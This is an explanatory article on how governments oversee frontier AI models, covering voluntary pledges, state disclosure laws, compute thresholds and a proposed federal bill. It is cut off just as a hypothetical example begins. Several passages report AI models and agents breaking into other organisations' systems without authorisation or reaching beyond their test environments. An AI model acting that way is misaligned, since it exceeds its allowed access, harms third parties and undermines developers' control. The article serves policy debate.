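# Government review of AI models, voluntary commitments and light-touch regulation

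## The ways a government can oversee an AI model

Governments oversee AI models by learning what a new model can do, checking it for danger and, under some rules, keeping it from the public. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a model as near enough if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A model's developer is the company that trains it, whether or not that company also sells access to it.

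Some people would leave safety to developers' voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Others favour light-touch regulation, which requires developers to disclose what they do, report incidents or submit to audits, but lets them release models without permission. A third group wants the government to examine each model before release and block the dangerous ones. The dangers include help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks and the loss of human control over AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

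### From training to release

A developer first collects and cleans an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Post-training then prepares the model for use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then combine the model with filters, web access and other software to make a product.

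Companies usually release a model in steps. Their own staff may use it first, then selected customers or partners, then everyone. Most leading developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves.

A government could require developers to notify it or get its permission before a large training run, which needs so many chips that it is hard to hide. It could ask for tests once training ends, before the developer's staff use the model, before partners get access, or before public release. After release, it could collect incident reports and order the developer to withdraw the model.

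Most proposals call for review just before public release, so they would reach a model that a company first uses internally late, and would never reach one that it keeps for itself. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that outsiders know little about the systems companies use internally. Those systems can be the strongest ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. For open-weight models, any check has to come before release, because a developer can shut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded.

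### The instruments in order of compulsion

The table lists the instruments in order, from the one that binds a developer least to the one that can undo a release. Liability is outside this order and comes last because it applies only after somebody has been harmed. The entries describe the usual form of each instrument, and actual laws vary.

| Instrument | Who acts | When | What follows a refusal |
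|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The developer | Whenever it chooses | Criticism, but no legal penalty for declining |
| Voluntary government testing | Government experts, with access the developer grants | Usually before release | No test, and the release goes ahead |
| Required disclosure | The developer publishes documents or reports to an agency | On a schedule, and after incidents | A fine or court order |
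| Required audit | An outside auditor | On a schedule, or before release | A fine or court order |
| Required government review | A government agency | Before release, or before internal use | The agency can delay or block the model |
| Licensing | The developer applies and an authority decides | Before training or release | The activity stays illegal |
| Recall | An agency orders a withdrawal | After release | Penalties, or a court order to shut off access |
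| Liability | Injured people or public lawyers sue | After harm | A judgment that the court can enforce |

Company promises now often take the form of a safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. The same document can move down the table unchanged. If a law obliges every large developer to publish a framework, publication becomes required disclosure, and if an outsider must check whether the company follows it, that check is an audit. Much of light-touch regulation similarly turns things that some companies already do into duties for all of them.

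Required review and licensing both let an official keep a model off the market, but they differ in what happens when the official does nothing. A review law may let the developer go ahead once a fixed period has passed without an objection. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for approval, however long that takes, so an understaffed office can delay an industry even if it finds no fault with any model.

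Governments can also require a license before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models. It suggests that only these developers should have access to the newest AI chips.

Liability doesn't require inspectors or a list of dangerous capabilities. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and it knows its own model better than any agency does. But a claimant has to show that the model caused the injury, and a court can collect no more than the company and its insurers have. Liability may work well enough for fraud or a faulty product, but it does less to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed everything the developer owns.

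### Whether a test is required, who runs it, and what a bad result can do

People who argue about "mandatory testing" or "government testing" often mean different things, because each phrase describes only part of a testing policy. Policies differ in whether the law requires a test, whether the developer, a private auditor or a government laboratory runs it, and whether a bad result stops the release or only goes into a report.

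Whether a test is required, who runs it and who decides on the release are separate choices. *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's safety report on its open-weight models of that name, describes how the company trained the larger model to misbehave, as an attacker might after downloading it, and then measured its skill in biology, chemistry and hacking. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in either biological and chemical risk or cyber risk. OpenAI chose to run the test, ran it and judged the result itself. A government laboratory could repeat the test at the company's invitation and have no say over the release. A law could also require the company to run the test and publish the result, without involving a government tester.

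Critics of an oversight system may object to who tests the models, whether the law requires testing, or whether the government can block a release. Those who suspect that companies are too lenient when testing their own models want someone else to do it. Others think the tests are honest but that commercial pressure overrides the results, so they want a power to block releases. A developer worried about delay may accept a legal duty to test, and even a government tester, and object only to the power to block.

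### Choosing the models: computing power and capability

A binding rule has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly done this by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that can include fractions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Lawmakers can also use training cost. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set its threshold at $100 million.

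A government that sets a compute threshold also has to decide what rules apply above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Of the four that give figures, two would license or monitor training above 10²⁵ operations and forbid it above 10²⁷, and a stricter one would forbid it above 10²⁴.

Computing power is an attractive basis for regulation because a regulator can measure it objectively and early, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before the run starts, so a rule based on computing power can apply before there is a model to test. Such a rule also spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* estimated in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

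Computing power is a proxy for danger, and it has become a less accurate one. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train models to reason, has also made the proxy less accurate. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year. An operation used for reasoning training can add more ability than one used for pre-training, so the sum of the two is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than the model before it, by Epoch's estimate.

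Developers can also deliberately stay below a computation threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more computation when the model is in use. The existing rules it surveys count only training computation. Developers report the figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them.

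The most direct evidence on this came in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). A rule based only on that threshold would miss these models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and McCandlish expected the change to bring more of the company's own models under regulation. The American threshold was therefore too high by 2026 for at least one leading company, though lowering it would restore much of the rule's coverage for a time.

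OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss instead, which reflects how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but pointed out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. This is a large omission. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

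Oversight can instead depend on what a model can do. Developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 also uses a capability threshold, for skill in cyber operations.

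A threshold based on a model's capabilities is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to measure. Testing can begin only once the model exists, and the result depends on how much effort the tester makes. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute looked at 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, comparing how long each would take a human with the fewest tokens, or fragments of text, that any AI agent needed to complete it. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a tester with a fixed budget will run out on the hardest tasks first and may conclude that the model cannot do them. Two laboratories acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

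*Beyond Training* treats computing power as a useful first screen, which seems sensible. A regulator can use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then test their capabilities to help decide what to do with them. Executive Order 14110 took a somewhat similar approach. It defined the models of concern as those that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

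### American policy from July 2023 to July 2025

Federal policy on frontier models began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced that leading AI companies had agreed, among other things, to test their models before release.

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, adding a legal duty to report. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a covered model or showing an intent to develop one. The company had to describe its training plans, its protection against intruders, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make a model fail or misbehave. The threshold was far lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at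 10²³ operations.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, along with their location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the government would have known where developers could train a covered model.

The reporting duty gave the government information but no power to block a model. Companies ran the tests themselves, and a bad result did not oblige them to withhold a model. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had run, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

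The reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose concerns diversity programmes, borders, climate policy and the economy, and does not mention AI. Trump could end the duty by executive order because Congress had never passed a statute imposing it.

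The new administration set out its own approach on 23 July 2025 in the *2025 AI Action Plan*. The plan condemned Biden's order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", and it recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. But it kept a role for government testing. It warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, known until that year as the AI Safety Institute, to lead evaluations of frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

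In the table's terms, that is voluntary government testing. Federal experts would examine the models, but developers would not have to submit them and the government would have no power to stop them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, called the section on evaluations one of the plan's most promising, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency decisions that followed.

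## The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments think that the company that builds a model is best placed to make it safe, and that customers, courts and its own reputation give it enough reason to do so. President Trump expressed this view in September 2026 after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, telling reporters, "They understand that they have to self-police," according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argues that developers who fear their own models can slow down without anyone's permission. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute, two Washington research institutes that favour free markets, have defended self-policing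 at more length.

Some supporters of voluntary commitments think AI can be dangerous. In an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks called the public alarm a "moral panic" but described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". These supporters disagree with advocates of regulation largely about who should deal with such a model.

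### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them that September. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the main promises: to test products internally and externally before release, protect systems against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content with watermarks or other means, and share information about risks and vulnerabilities. Protection of model weights got particular attention. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes earlier warnings from American officials that China might try to steal leading companies' models.

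In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, says in Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that officials knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. The 2023 text is therefore an awkward precedent for replacing legislation with promises.

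Less than a week after the July announcement, leading developers also founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on technical evaluations, benchmarks and industry standards, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) were more specific than the earlier promises about when a company would stop. Sixteen companies from several continents signed them in May 2024 at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. If the company could not bring the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

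The resulting safety frameworks set out procedures for carrying out the general promise, including who decides whether to release a model. A company can also revise its framework at any time.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

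The document is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Most of it describes four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording The Tribune quotes in *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

The first layer is internal controls. During both training and deployment, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developer intends), with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The hacking clause followed disclosures by three developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models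 reaching beyond their test environments. Because the controls start during training, they could catch problems that a check just before public release would catch late or miss.

The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any faults.

For the third layer, the company brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work as intended. This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works well even if the company had found a dangerous ability through that monitoring and decided to accept the risk.

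The last layer is a committee of independent board members. The staff who run the controls and the internal and external auditors report to it directly, so problems can reach the board without going through the executives who want to launch a product. The committee must ensure that the company fixes those problems.

The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies don't have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them. The accord also doesn't specify any test result that would stop a model. On this point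 it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which require each company to set its own threshold.

Sanger reported that the companies had also committed to embedding outside experts in their development process, who would have the power to raise the alarm. The four layers don't include this commitment. Amodei had called for embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to have them, so that may be where the idea came from.

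In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, examines the wording of the accord. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, and Martin says any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove them false. The only "will" he finds is in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. But the last sentence is firmer than he allows, because the signatories say there that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. They also say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord a start, so at least some of the signatories see self-policing as compatible with later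 legislation.

### The arguments for self-policing

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model is how responsible development should work, because a developer knows its own model better than outsiders do. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos, found that it could discover and exploit security flaws across the digital economy, and decided not to release it to the public for the time being. Without any order from officials, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences. Trump made a similar point about outsiders after the September meeting, when he said that it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex.

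Lyons argues that a drug's risks can be measured because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model can meet an almost endless variety of requests and behave in ways nobody foresaw. On this view, if developers with full access cannot predict their models' failures, a government office has little hope of certifying a model as safe. But that unpredictability is as good a reason to distrust a developer's assurance as a government's certificate. The argument still supports seeking developers' cooperation under any system, because they will usually notice trouble first.

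A second argument is that a company can revise a promise in an afternoon, while Congress may take years to pass a law and years more to correct it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute article, praises the accord's flexibility, including each company's freedom to choose its auditor. Some evidence suggests that rules and plans for AI become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of a House task force on AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By 2026, the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations also failed to cover most of Anthropic's new models. But a company can weaken a promise as fast as it can improve one. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, told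 the Los Angeles Times that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next, but he concluded that the accord is "no substitute for hard law".

Defenders also expect market pressure to discourage carelessness. Sacks made this case in a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sacks argued that after this episode it was good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability, because customers avoid models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorised ways. A company whose product enabled a destructive cyberattack would also face enormous liability. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The decision fits this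 account, since no statute required it.

Customers can punish only what they hear about, though. Some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS. Reputation works better for faults that users run into every day, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, than for rare and hidden dangers, such as an ability to help design a pathogen.

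Lyons would let standards develop from experience. Courts would hear cases about actual injuries and learn which abilities and design choices cause harm, and practitioners would turn those lessons into common standards. He admits this is slower and messier than licensing, but thinks it adapts better. Because the method relies on past injuries, it suits frequent and modest harms but gives little guidance about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

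The last argument is that an early mistake in law is hard to undo. Large companies can pay for government approval more easily than start-ups can, Lyons writes, so licensing could protect the firms it was meant to restrain and give them reason to defend it. Licensing would also push developers towards similar products. Sacks told Fox Business in June 2026 that an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines) could cause America to lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months. He said he was open to regulation if evidence of a problem appeared. The actual cost of review is a separate and disputed question.

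### How a promise can gain legal force

No statute requires a company to make a voluntary commitment, but a company that breaks one can face consequences under older laws, most directly consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and Londono suggests that it could punish a company that breaks its public promises under the accord. The FTC could easily make a case against a company that announced an outside audit and never hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", so the accord's vague wording protects its signatories. By October 2026 the FTC was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

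Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about matters that would affect their decision to buy. If it describes safety controls that do not exist, its shareholders or the Securities and Exchange Commission can sue. But a frank warning can protect the company from such suits without making its models any safer. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, which Duball cites, warns that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could cause real-world harm.

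A customer can also write a promise into a contract and sue if the developer breaks it. Without such a clause, the customer has little to enforce. Meta's safety framework, for example, creates no contractual rights for customers or partners by itself, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. Insurers could charge more or refuse cover if a developer has no outside audit, although they have few past losses from which to price an AI disaster. Governments could set conditions on what they buy, and American federal buyers could require the accord's four layers. An analyst at the data company PitchBook told investors in October 2026 that $13.5 billion of American defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI. All of these routes depend on a buyer or insurer who cares enough to ask, and they offer nothing to bystanders without a contract.

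Bystanders can sue for negligence, and Londono also counts such suits among the existing checks. A court has to decide how a reasonably careful developer would have behaved, and common industry practice is evidence of that. If most leading companies hire outside auditors, a claimant can cite a company's failure to do so as evidence of negligence, even if that company never signed the accord. It is still unclear how much this would help claimants. In late October 2026, a White House task force had only begun to consider how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

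### Companies that mark their own work

Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, objects that other dangerous industries do not certify themselves. Khanna (2026) wrote in October that airlines do not certify their own planes, drug manufacturers their own products, or nuclear operators their own plants. He also said that Zuckerberg had drafted the pledge.

Supporters of the accord can reply that the outside auditor and the independent directors are there to meet this objection. This is better than a company only testing itself, but the company chooses the auditor, and the accord does not stop it from limiting what the auditor sees or replacing one who is too strict. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

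In his September post, Sacks himself told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR, a well-known evaluator of AI models, is independent, because he considers it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, a leading candidate for the accord's third layer does not qualify, and companies that want to meet the standard need someone else to decide which auditors do. To address this, Khanna would have auditors report to a government agency (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026), which would require a law.

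### When a careful firm loses to a careless one

Even an honest developer with a good auditor has to worry about its rivals. Suppose that two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. Each can take care, which costs it 1, or rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one rushes, it releases better models sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Each firm that rushes also causes accidents, which cost A and B 2 each because the public loses trust in the whole industry. The table uses these invented numbers and gives A's profit first and B's second.

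| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **A rushes** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

If B takes care, A makes 6 by rushing and only 4 by taking care. If B rushes, A makes 1 by rushing and loses 1 by taking care. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore rush and make 1 each, although they would have made 4 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not change any number in the table, even if both firms mean it when they sign. The table also leaves out harm to everyone else, which would make the result worse for the public than for the firms.

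Martin describes the same pressure in the actual industry. He writes that a company has a business reason to move money, staff and computing power into safety only if an extra dollar spent there brings in as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, which leaves it little room to spend more on safety than its business interests justify.

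A fine or court judgment could change the outcome if it is large and likely enough. In the example, rushing always brings an extra 2, so an expected penalty of more than 2 makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does. If a careless firm has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the penalty has to exceed 8.

Customers could have the same effect. Sacks in effect argues that a careless firm would not win 8 out of 10, because buyers would leave it for a more reliable one. If rushing alone wins less than 6, being careful is the better choice in every case and the firms need no regulator. Whether the AI market works this way probably depends on the danger. Buyers have good reason to avoid an agent that breaks into other people's systems, but they may not care whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon.

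The firms might also cooperate because they will meet again. Suppose they play the game with each new generation of models, and each takes care until it sees the other rush, after which both rush in every later round. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 3 in each later round. Cheating does not pay if the firm values profit in the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the same profit in this one. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, the figure rises to about 63 per cent. Published audits would help to sustain such an agreement by exposing cheating sooner, but the accord does not require them. The agreement also fails if either firm believes that the next model will decide the race, because that firm then expects no later profits to lose.

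Sacks thinks cooperation should be easy, because Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow down together whenever they choose. He also accuses them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can form a cartel. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions for joint work on safety, and Martin thinks companies could read Trump's signature on the accord as a hint that federal enforcers would not act against them. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would hold only while nobody else could catch up by rushing, and the accord does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any developer in China.

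## The case for light-touch law: disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

Supporters of light-touch regulation want the law to make developers show how they manage risks, but to let the company decide whether to release a model. Unlike the White House accord, a statute can bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and it can make carelessness harder to hide by making reports and audits public.

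The argument also starts from the fact that lawmakers cannot yet tell which tests or safeguards work. They can still require companies to write down what they do, report what goes wrong and let an outsider check. Those records may later support stricter rules or show that they are unnecessary. These ideas have unusually wide backing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, named disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing as measures that both the large developers and safety advocates support.

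The price of this approach is that a company may publish an alarming report and lawfully release the model on the same day.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds the three very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

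Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to mass casualties or huge property damage by helping with weapons, attacking on its own or escaping its developer's control. Developers must also publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York's usual limit is 72 hours.

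| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

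The Illinois dates and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its clause despite a strong lobbying campaign, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. Illinois also strengthened companies' internal channels for employees to report problems and barred its cities from writing their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

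The duty to follow the published framework matters more than the duty to publish it. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law under these statutes, while under a voluntary system it risks only embarrassment and perhaps a consumer-protection case. But the threat of fines for broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, and the Illinois auditor checks only whether a company met the standards it set for itself.

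The fines are also small. A developer with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. At Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the top Illinois fine equals about six hours of sales. If releasing a model a month early is worth far more than that, a company that considers only money will release it and pay the fine. These laws therefore rely mostly on making information public and on how customers, investors and courts respond to it.

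### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and sorts developers into tiers by the financial amounts in the table, which cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

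| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, report on risks from internal use |
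| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

Because the bill counts spending, it covers a type of company that the state laws treat lightly. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells little could train a leading model while its annual revenue is below $500 million. The bill would still require it to have a safety framework and an annual audit.

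Registration is the closest the bill comes to licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file that names its owners and contacts. But the bill gives officials no power to refuse a proper filing, and the fine for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day. Most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million for each day they continue. That maximum is about 8 per cent of daily sales for a company with Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so a long violation would cost much more than a state fine.

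The compliance auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework, while the verification organization judges whether the framework, and the company's controls in practice, are good enough. This closes part of the gap in the Illinois law, because a company with a weak framework could pass the compliance audit and still fail verification. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks.

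Under a debatable definition, safeguards are "good enough" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. On a simple reading, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage has an expected cost of $500 million, and it would pass if its expected benefits were worth $600 million. Many people would refuse that trade, especially if the company's customers got the benefits and strangers bore the risk. The definition also requires a verifier to value benefits that the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

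To get a license, a verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the organization seriously departs from its plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of oversight, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, whereas a test written into a statute would stay fixed.

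The bill goes beyond disclosure in one respect, by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if the Secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other models could go ahead without clearance. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way, which would give developers some certainty about who can stop them and how to appeal. Trahan has called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", as Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

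### A year under the bill

Suppose the bill has been law long enough for every duty to apply, and a developer called Calder has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. Calder belongs to the top tier.

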